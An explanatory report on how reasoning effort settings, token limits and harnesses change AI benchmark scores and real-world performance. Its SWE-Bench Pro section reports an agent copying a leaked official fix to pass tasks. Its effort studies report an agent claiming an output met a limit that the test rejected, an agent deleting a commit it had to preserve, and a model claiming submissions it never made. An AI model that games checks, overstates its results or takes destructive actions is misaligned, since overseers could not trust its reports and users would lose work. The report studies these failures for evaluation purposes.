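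Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to make the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Evidence of how people use effort settings is rare, and in this case the default largely determined how much effort they got, even with reminders.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns. In the second change, on March 26, Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, because the cached history would have expired by then and a shorter history would take less computation to process. The software should have cleared the reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the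 reasoning from the current turn was lost.

As the model kept working, it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes these made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected. For these users, cost would have been a misleading measure of effort, because they paid more while the model had less of its own reasoning to work with. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

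The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it when releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, because the model tends to write at length. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the model's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Anthropic's evaluations detected the effect of medium effort, which the company judged small enough to accept, but they missed the other two problems. The reasoning bug passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, which automated tests seldom include. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how reasoning was displayed, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic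 took more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing showed no drop from the length instruction in the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. The company later ran a broader set while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so users seemed to be reporting a vague general decline, and their complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic has not published how much each change contributed. It promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

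Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo reported that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once, and that it needed more correction. That shift began around the time of the lower default effort and before the reasoning bug. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. Another user, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, complained of sloppy work with effort set to max. The lower default can't explain that complaint, although the reasoning bug might.

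Nolan also reports that, at the time, Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude. An evaluator therefore needs to check both the default and whether users can change it. Defaults can also differ between a provider's products. After the reversal, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh unless the user chose otherwise, while Anthropic gives high as the model's API default.

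### Why defaults are lower than test settings

Delays matter more in real use because a user is often waiting, whereas benchmark runs are usually unattended. Fable 5.2 at max effort takes almost four minutes to produce the first token of its answer, according to Artificial Analysis. On the Rails tickets, raising the effort from medium to max lengthened Astra's runs from 9 minutes to 24. Averages understate the problem, because occasional very long waits made Claude Code seem frozen.

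The other reason is cost, which was about five times as high at max as at medium in the Rails runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. With an increase like that, a subscriber with a fixed allowance could run roughly a fifth as many tasks. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), Anthropic sets the default effort at the level where token use matches what most people would want to spend on a task.

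Lower defaults also reduce the computing capacity a provider needs. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic lowered the Claude Code default because it was short of capacity. The company said that it does not degrade its models to serve demand, and Cherny attributed the change to user complaints about token use. Either reason could lead to a lower default, so the change alone can't show which explanation is correct.

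Effort also affects how much the agent relies on the user. Hallie explains that at lower effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of spending tokens to find it. Most benchmarks have no user to answer. A benchmark run at default effort may therefore underestimate how well the same setting works for a user who answers the agent's questions, though the user then does part of the work.

### When the test allows less

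A token limit that is too low makes a model fail questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On the school mathematics problems described earlier, Verma raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens for 512 of the questions, and 197 answers improved while none became worse. Raising it again from 1,024 to 4,096 on all 1,319 questions improved no answers and made one worse. Average use rose by 2.9 tokens, because almost every answer had already fit within the lower limit. Finding a limit high enough not to affect the results takes little computation for short questions like these. For agents, however, raising the limit can keep improving results up to the highest limits anyone has tried.

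Cost can also force a tester to run a model at lower effort than some users will. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of how effort settings affect agents, left out the max setting of the proprietary models because it was too expensive to run.

UK AISI has done the most work on limits for agents. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular on private sets of hacking tasks. UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million total tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

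McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, then tested whether this holds outside hacking. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The harness reported whether each answer was correct in one condition and only confirmed that the answer was saved in the other. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as solved if any of them was correct. The table compares the upper end of the limits in published evaluations with the limit in the study. Of the three benchmarks not mentioned earlier, HealthBench tests medical advice, and the other two are sets of expert-level questions, one in mathematics and one across many fields.

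| Benchmark | Typical published limit (total tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

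The token limits evaluators currently use are therefore low enough to distort scores on some benchmarks but not on others. The gain from raising a limit also depends on the starting point. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published evaluations of Terminal-Bench use limits from roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, so those with the lowest limits miss far more of the gain than those with the highest.

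The FrontierMath figure needs some caution because the study used only 12 of its problems. The Humanity's Last Exam figure does too, because the gain there was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it was not. A programmer with good tests can give a model that feedback, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer usually can't, and would not know which of several submitted answers to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

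Other studies also found that the value of a larger budget depends on the task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions kept improving as the budget grew, but the gains eventually shrank, and beyond a certain point starting a new attempt worked better than extending the old one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive security benchmark with a defensive one. Agents solved more of the offensive tasks with a larger budget, which they used to explore further and recover from mistakes. The larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive tasks, where agents often kept searching after they had already missed the crucial information.

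### Effects on time horizons and trends

A fixed token limit distorts results most on the longest tasks, because they need the most tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. As a rough guide, agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit under 30 million tokens.

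The effort allowed in a test directly affects the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. UK AISI defines it here as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its hacking tasks, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Someone who read only the lower figure would conclude that these models couldn't reliably complete tasks that take a person half a working day.

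The token limit also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports corresponding doubling times of 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

The trend steepens because newer models gain more from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while later models generally kept improving at larger ones. Newer models solved harder tasks on every benchmark in this part of the analysis and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. They did not always need fewer tokens. A limit that was adequate for last year's model can therefore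 be too low for this year's, and an evaluator who keeps it to make results comparable will underestimate the improvement.

UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The newer models' advantage applies mainly to long single runs. They gained less than older models from several separate attempts, presumably because they more often succeed on the first.

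### Reporting a curve instead of a score

UK AISI argues that evaluators should report a capability curve, which shows the score at every budget up to the limit, instead of a single number. The calculation is simple. For a budget of *t* tokens,

y(*t*) = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all runs.

Suppose a test consists of five runs, each with a limit of 10 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The score is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. Someone whose product stops each run at 1 million tokens should expect a 40% success rate, even though the published score would be 80%.

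The curve also shows whether the limit was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling before the limit *L*:

g = (y(*L*) − y(*L*/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

In the example, g is 20 ÷ 0.301, or about 66 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the runs stopped much too early. The researchers consider a curve nearly level when its slope is below 1 point. All six models were still above that threshold at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, but all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench. If a curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound for that setup. If it is flat, more tokens would add little in the same harness, though a different harness might still do better.

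An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by checking which runs would have succeeded under each smaller limit, as *Beyond Success Rate* does. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit, which may be wrong if the agent knows its limit. In *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, agents can check how many tokens remain, and an agent that sees it is running out might submit an answer early. In that case, the evaluator needs separate runs at the smaller limit.

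The main objection to large budgets is their price. UK AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, so each equal gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast success rates at large budgets from cheaper runs, and on a "minimum informative budget", above which extra tokens no longer make harder tasks solvable.

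### Typical use or the most a user could obtain

The right effort setting and limit depend on what the test is meant to find out. A company that wants to know how well a model will work for its staff should test it at the default effort of the product they will use, with that product's limits and no more feedback than staff could give the model. The Claude Code case supports starting from the default, since most users kept it even when Anthropic pointed out the alternative. If the company plans to set a different level for everyone, it should test that level.

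A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a network needs to know what a determined user could get from it. Such a user can select max effort, pay for long runs and try again after a failure. They can also tell whether an attack worked. UK AISI's long runs cost $10 on average, about 30 times as much as the median request in the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues published, but that would deter few serious attackers. A low score at typical effort would therefore be poor evidence of safety. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to change a risk assessment. Scores at lower effort are also useful, because they indicate what people with little money could do.

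A cost-conscious buyer also needs to know how much effort is worth paying for. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again when the limit is so high that hopeless runs continue for a long time. In the Rails figures, a solved run costs about $7 for GPT-6 Astra at medium and $12 at max. For Claude Fable 5.1, the cost rises from $29 to $60 with no more tickets solved. For GPT-5.6 Luna, max was the only tested setting that solved any tickets, at about $1.80 per solved run. A buyer who cares only about cost per success would run Astra and Fable at their defaults and Luna at max.

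An evaluation can allow more effort than typical use in some respects and less than a determined user could get in others. McFadyen and colleagues gave models millions of tokens and up to 999 submissions, far more than an ordinary user would. But they ran the models at high or xhigh effort instead of max, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and a simple harness. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what additional computation could achieve. A reader could estimate typical use from such data by taking the runs without feedback, counting only the first answer and reading the curve at the budget that users have. An evaluator who wanted to estimate the most a determined user could get would have to rerun the models at max, with a harness designed for the task.

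## How a change in effort changes the result

An evaluator who has measured an effort gap of 4 has no general formula for how far users' success rate will fall below the published score, because the same increase in effort can raise one score, leave another unchanged and lower a third. On the Rails tickets, max effort doubled the cost of Claude Fable 5.1 without raising its score, while GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 18 points for 2.7 times the cost.

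A separate formula for each benchmark would not work either. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a physical apparatus and asked which outside controls had produced the changes at each of six steps. When effort was raised from low to high on the same 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied between apparatuses. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a device that makes mechanical stress visible. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so that fall amounts to two answers, but the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

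### Which tasks a model solves at each setting

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, by Kaiser Sun and colleagues, examines results on individual tasks as well as average scores. The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model, they changed the effort setting and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Two benchmarks require a single answer: AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions, four attempts each). In the other two, the model works as an agent on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, with one run per task at each setting.

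Let S(low) be the set of tasks a model solves at low effort and S(high) the set it solves at high effort. If more effort only ever added solutions, the sets would be nested: S(high) would contain everything in S(low). In general, though,

change in tasks solved = tasks only in S(high) − tasks only in S(low),

and a benchmark score reveals only the difference between the two terms. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings. Losses also occur when the total rises. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but this was 21 gained and five lost, and it had four attempts at each of the five.

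Some of these reversals are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at low effort and an 80% chance at high. With one run at each setting, it has a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) of succeeding at low effort and failing at high, even though high effort is better for that task. Sol's result on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence that xhigh is worse than high. If each of the 13 tasks that changed result had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

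Sun and colleagues acknowledged this problem and checked their result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per setting for five of their models. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. Even so, they report that these reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance". The study therefore doesn't establish that higher effort makes particular tasks harder, but a user who runs each task once at a higher setting can't count on keeping every success from a lower one.

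### The cost of effort on tasks the model can already solve

Sun and colleagues found that costs rose sharply with effort even on tasks that a model had solved at every setting. They compared only these tasks to rule out the possibility that higher effort costs more simply because the model gets further with hard tasks. From low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, the mean cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's mean cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was a factor of 42.

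Reasoning accounts for only part of the increase in cost. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol made an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, which raised the charge for input from $0.17 to $0.60. Users also wait longer, and when the researchers included waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, the mean cost at xhigh rose from $1.24 to $4.62. This estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text.

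Turning reasoning off can also raise costs by making trajectories longer. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Without reasoning, it used no reasoning tokens, but its input cost was about 2.6 cents, up from 0.2 cents at low effort, and its total cost was 4.6 times as high. An evaluator who counted only reasoning tokens would conclude that the setting without reasoning used less computation.

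*ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for a working sequence of tools, found that lower effort did not reliably reduce output tokens per solved task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number at every effort level. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at any other level, including medium (9,741).

### Leaked answers and other changes of strategy

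The original version of SWE-Bench Pro makes higher effort look more useful than it is, because the copy of the code given to the agent can include later changes, including the developers' own fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

In one task from the Open Library project, Sol without reasoning used the description and the code to fix the fault in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official repair, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. That took 27 calls and cost $1.00, and both runs count as solved.

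The researchers then built a corrected version that removed the history and limited internet access to approved package registries. Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its rate at low. It still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh and 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning-enabled setting with its highest tested setting.

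| Model | Original: lowest → highest | Gain, in points | Corrected: lowest → highest | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 45.5 | 47.7% → 56.8% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 15.9 | 50.0% → 61.4% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 15.9 | 59.1% → 59.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 25.0 | 56.8% → 50.0% | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 4.5 | 54.5% → 43.2% | −11.4 |
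| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 47.7 | 25.0% → 54.5% | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 27.3 | 54.5% → 70.5% | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 25.0 | 54.5% → 72.7% | 18.2 |

The gain from effort is smaller in the corrected version for every model, and the average drops from 26 points to 8. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 points because there are only 44 tasks, so the figures for single models are unreliable. The scoring rule also counts a repair that cost more than $5 as a failure, which may lower scores at the most expensive settings. The overall pattern is still a reason for caution about high-effort scores, because the part of a score that came from copying published repairs will not carry over to a user's own fault, which has no published repair.

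Higher effort also led agents to check their work more. Between Claude Sonnet 5's lowest and highest settings, the mean number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on the Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both. These checks don't always match the benchmark's own. In a task about designing DNA sequences, Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected it. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 at max was supposed to remove secrets from a repository, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it had to preserve.

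### Tasks on which effort helps greatly

The largest gains come from a laboratory problem in *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026). An agent heats a plate of unknown material, fits a simulator to the temperature readings and reports the material's properties, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out a physical effect, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so its best fit can look almost perfect but give the wrong conductivity. The score is the width of the range plus, if the true value lies outside it, 40 times the distance from the range to the true value, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong answers receive the worst scores.

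The researchers registered their main prediction in advance, that Claude Opus 5.5 would score better at max effort than at its default.

| Opus 5.5 setting | Ranges containing the true value | Score compared with default | Median output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium (default) | 62% | – | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| high | 76% | 2.9 times better | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| xhigh | 97% | 28 times better | 47,200 | $1.54 |
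| max | 93% | 23 times better | 75,700 | $2.96 |

Opus named the missing effect in 35% of runs at medium effort and 92% at xhigh. Telling it to report wider ranges did not help. Telling it the best strategy improved its score 2.5 times, far less than xhigh did. A laboratory that read the result for max and then used Opus at its default effort would get ranges that miss the true value more than a third of the time.

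Coverage is slightly lower at max mostly because of a limit on input tokens. In 33 of 198 runs at max, across all task types, Opus used up its 600,000 input tokens without submitting an answer, although it claimed to have submitted one in 16 of them. With twice the limit, 22 of the 33 runs ended in a submission, and coverage on the tasks with missing physics rose to 99%.

The gain depended on the model as well as the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved greatly at max. Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as many tokens with reasoning on but did not improve. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, almost as many as Opus at max, but its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. GPT-6 Astra reached 94% with 3,300 tokens because it designed gentler and shorter experiments in which the faulty simulator was still accurate. Output token counts therefore can't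 predict scores across models.

More effort also helps with other kinds of agent work. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on company data workflows, and the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. The step from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at low effort and all of them at high. In a harder condition, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%.

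### Tasks on which effort does little or harm

More reasoning can't help much when the model lacks the information to reason about. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks such as counting objects and tracing paths in images. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to xhigh made each item almost 100 times as expensive and lifted accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or seven more correct answers out of 85. Spending 31 times as much per item on Claude Fable 5 didn't improve its accuracy. According to the study, the models failed because they didn't extract the evidence they needed from the image.

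In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), Kimi and Qwen models used more than 20 times as many output tokens as Claude for each new maze tile they discovered. They also explored more of the maze, but each solved one maze, while Claude solved four. They usually failed to work out what a switch did. On another set of mazes, turning on extended thinking raised the total solved from 27 to 30 of 45, while removing the written description of the maze's state changed the total by 22.

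Extra effort also has no measurable benefit when the model already gets full marks. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rebuilt old software at five effort levels. The researchers chose one of the two tasks because the model seemed to have room to improve, having passed 29 of 31 checks. The two failures were errors in the checking program, and after the researchers fixed it, every effort level scored 31 out of 31. The highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

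The clearest case of higher effort harming results comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in small simulated teams. In some of the tasks, the team needs something done that is nobody's job, such as moving a colleague's order ahead of a price rise, and the model has to notice this unprompted. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 52% of these tests at its lightest reasoning setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more output tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so whether its effort rose or fell depends on which of the two an evaluator measures. It concentrated on its assigned work and read less of the team's shared files, where the problem was.

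The other five models that Wu and colleagues tested at both settings all improved on these tasks, and their overall scores rose by 2.7 to 5.7 points. All six did worse at negotiating with a pushy teammate. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, gave in during 90% of runs at the lightest setting and 96% at the high setting. How much this matters is debatable, because the deals models accepted after giving in were still worth 93% of the team's best possible total.

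A limit on the number of steps can make extra effort lower an agent's pass rate. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents 20 steps to sort out conflicting reports from other agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of tasks at low effort and 3.0% at high effort, where it ran out of steps 89.2% of the time. Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive loops. The pass rates of the nine other models run at both settings changed by between −0.2 and +7.0 points. When the researchers raised the limit to 40 steps for Gemini 3.8 Flash, its pass rate rose from 12.8% to 29.2%.

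### Long reasoning and wrong answers

Researchers had already questioned whether longer reasoning is better before effort settings became common. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems, using two small models with 1.5 billion parameters. They ranked each question's answers by length, which kept question difficulty constant. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy rose and then fell as answers grew longer, peaking at the second or fourth shortest answer. In the fourth combination, the shortest answers were the most accurate.

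The relationship was stronger across different questions. On the harder problem set, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The extra length didn't necessarily cause the errors. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, and some of the longest answers may have been wrong only because they reached the study's limit of about 8,000 tokens. Similarly, if a company finds in its usage logs from current models that the longest runs fail most often, shortening them won't necessarily make them succeed.

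Removing reasoning gives better evidence of what it contributes. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark text that an agent could do without, such as repeated plans and facts already in the history. They deleted the marked text from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked on software and tool-use tasks. This removed 41% to 46% of the reasoning and largely preserved performance. In a separate test on the software tasks, deleting marked text from earlier turns significantly changed the agent's next action in 3% of cases, while deleting all earlier reasoning did so in 25%. However, removing the marked text after the first turn of the tool-use tasks reduced the share solved from 75.3% to 65.6%.

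So two runs with the same number of reasoning tokens can contain very different amounts of useful work, which is another reason an effort ratio doesn't translate into a difference in scores.

### Which tasks are likely to gain

These studies suggest several features to look for, with varying support.

- **Room to improve.** A model that already solves every task can't score higher. This is true by definition, but the rebuilt software shows that evaluators can misjudge how much room there is.
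- **Room within the limits.** Extra reasoning fills the context window and uses up token budgets. The evidence here is good, because Weston and colleagues and Lai and colleagues changed the limits directly and scores rose. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models.
- **A missing step that the model can work out.** Opus 5.5 had, or could collect, all the data it needed to discover the missing physics. The models in the image and maze studies apparently lacked a usable account of what was in front of them. This explanation is plausible but came after the results, and it is hard to apply in advance. *CaveBench* also depends on reading images, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 14.5 points there.
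- **A chance to recover from mistakes.** Gains were large in tool search and in UK AISI's hacking tasks, where an agent can see that an attempt has failed and try another. No study here varied this feature while keeping everything else the same.

Models are not good at predicting how much reasoning effort they need for a task. Sun and colleagues showed models the task description and asked them to choose the lowest effort level that would be enough. Their choices had no consistent advantage over random ones in cost or accuracy.

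A small trial is a better guide. Weston and colleagues first noticed the effect of max effort in 20 runs on four practice tasks, and it appeared again on 66 new tasks. Wani and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns beyond moderate effort in every model family they compared. They recommend starting at medium or high effort on a representative set of tasks and moving up only if the next level adds enough accuracy to justify its cost.

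### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If nobody can tell in advance which tasks need more effort, a user can run every task at low effort and repeat only the failures at the highest setting. Suppose a low-effort run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a high-effort run costs *C*. The expected cost per task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is less than *C* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*C*. If a low-effort run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, and a high-effort run costs $3, the average is $2.20 instead of $3. The real saving is usually smaller, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the ones that cost most at high.

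Sun and colleagues calculated the results of this method from their existing runs. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Four of the eight models cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88.3%.

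Escalation's success rates are less impressive than they look, because it gets two attempts where the fixed setting gets one. It keeps every success from the first run and adds those from the second, so when the rates are calculated from recorded runs, it can't do worse than the highest setting alone. A fairer comparison, on the DeepSWE runs, allows every method a second attempt after a failure.

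| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

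For every model, two attempts at the top setting solved the most tasks, scoring 3 to 14 points higher than escalation. With Sol, escalation scored 3 points lower but cost 37% less, a tradeoff many users would accept. With Luna, it scored 14 points lower and saved 12 cents per task.

Escalation also needs a reliable way to tell that the first attempt failed. These calculations use the benchmark's grader for this. A developer with a good set of tests has something close to a grader, but someone who asks a medical question doesn't, and would keep a wrong low-effort answer without knowing that a second run was needed.

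## How the harness changes effort and scores

Even when the effort setting and token limit stay the same, a model's effort depends on the harness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. To see where such differences come from, it helps to split the effort of a run into two parts:

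total effort = number of steps × average effort per step,

where a step is one model call and any tool calls that follow from it. The table gives the effect to expect from each harness choice.

| Harness choice | Effort per step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Retain earlier reasoning | Lower, because the model doesn't have to repeat its thinking | Lower, because it builds on what it has learned |
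| Cut off the oldest history (truncation) | Less input, but more reasoning if the model has to rediscover lost facts | Higher, if it also repeats lost actions |
| Summarise the history (compaction) | Less input after each summary, plus the cost of writing it | Lower than with truncation, if the summary keeps what matters |
| Add tools | Less reasoning, more tool calls | Higher or lower |
| Limit the number of steps | No direct effect | Capped |
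| Retry after errors | No direct effect | Higher, if the count includes failed calls |
| Stop at the first answer or carry on | No direct effect | Higher if the run carries on |

The best public data on these choices come from ARC-AGI-3, because its organisers and OpenAI have both run the same model on the same games in different harnesses.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that test how well an AI agent learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions. Players must experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

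The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical human tester needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls are not actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between two moves without losing points.

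To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level that slowly would earn at most 4% for that level. But a model that is stopped also loses the points for every later level. In a game with five levels weighted from 1 to 5, a model might need six times the human number of actions to work out the rules on the first level, then play the other four at human speed. It would score 94% without the limit and 0% with it, the same as a model that never worked out the rules. Such cases may be rare.

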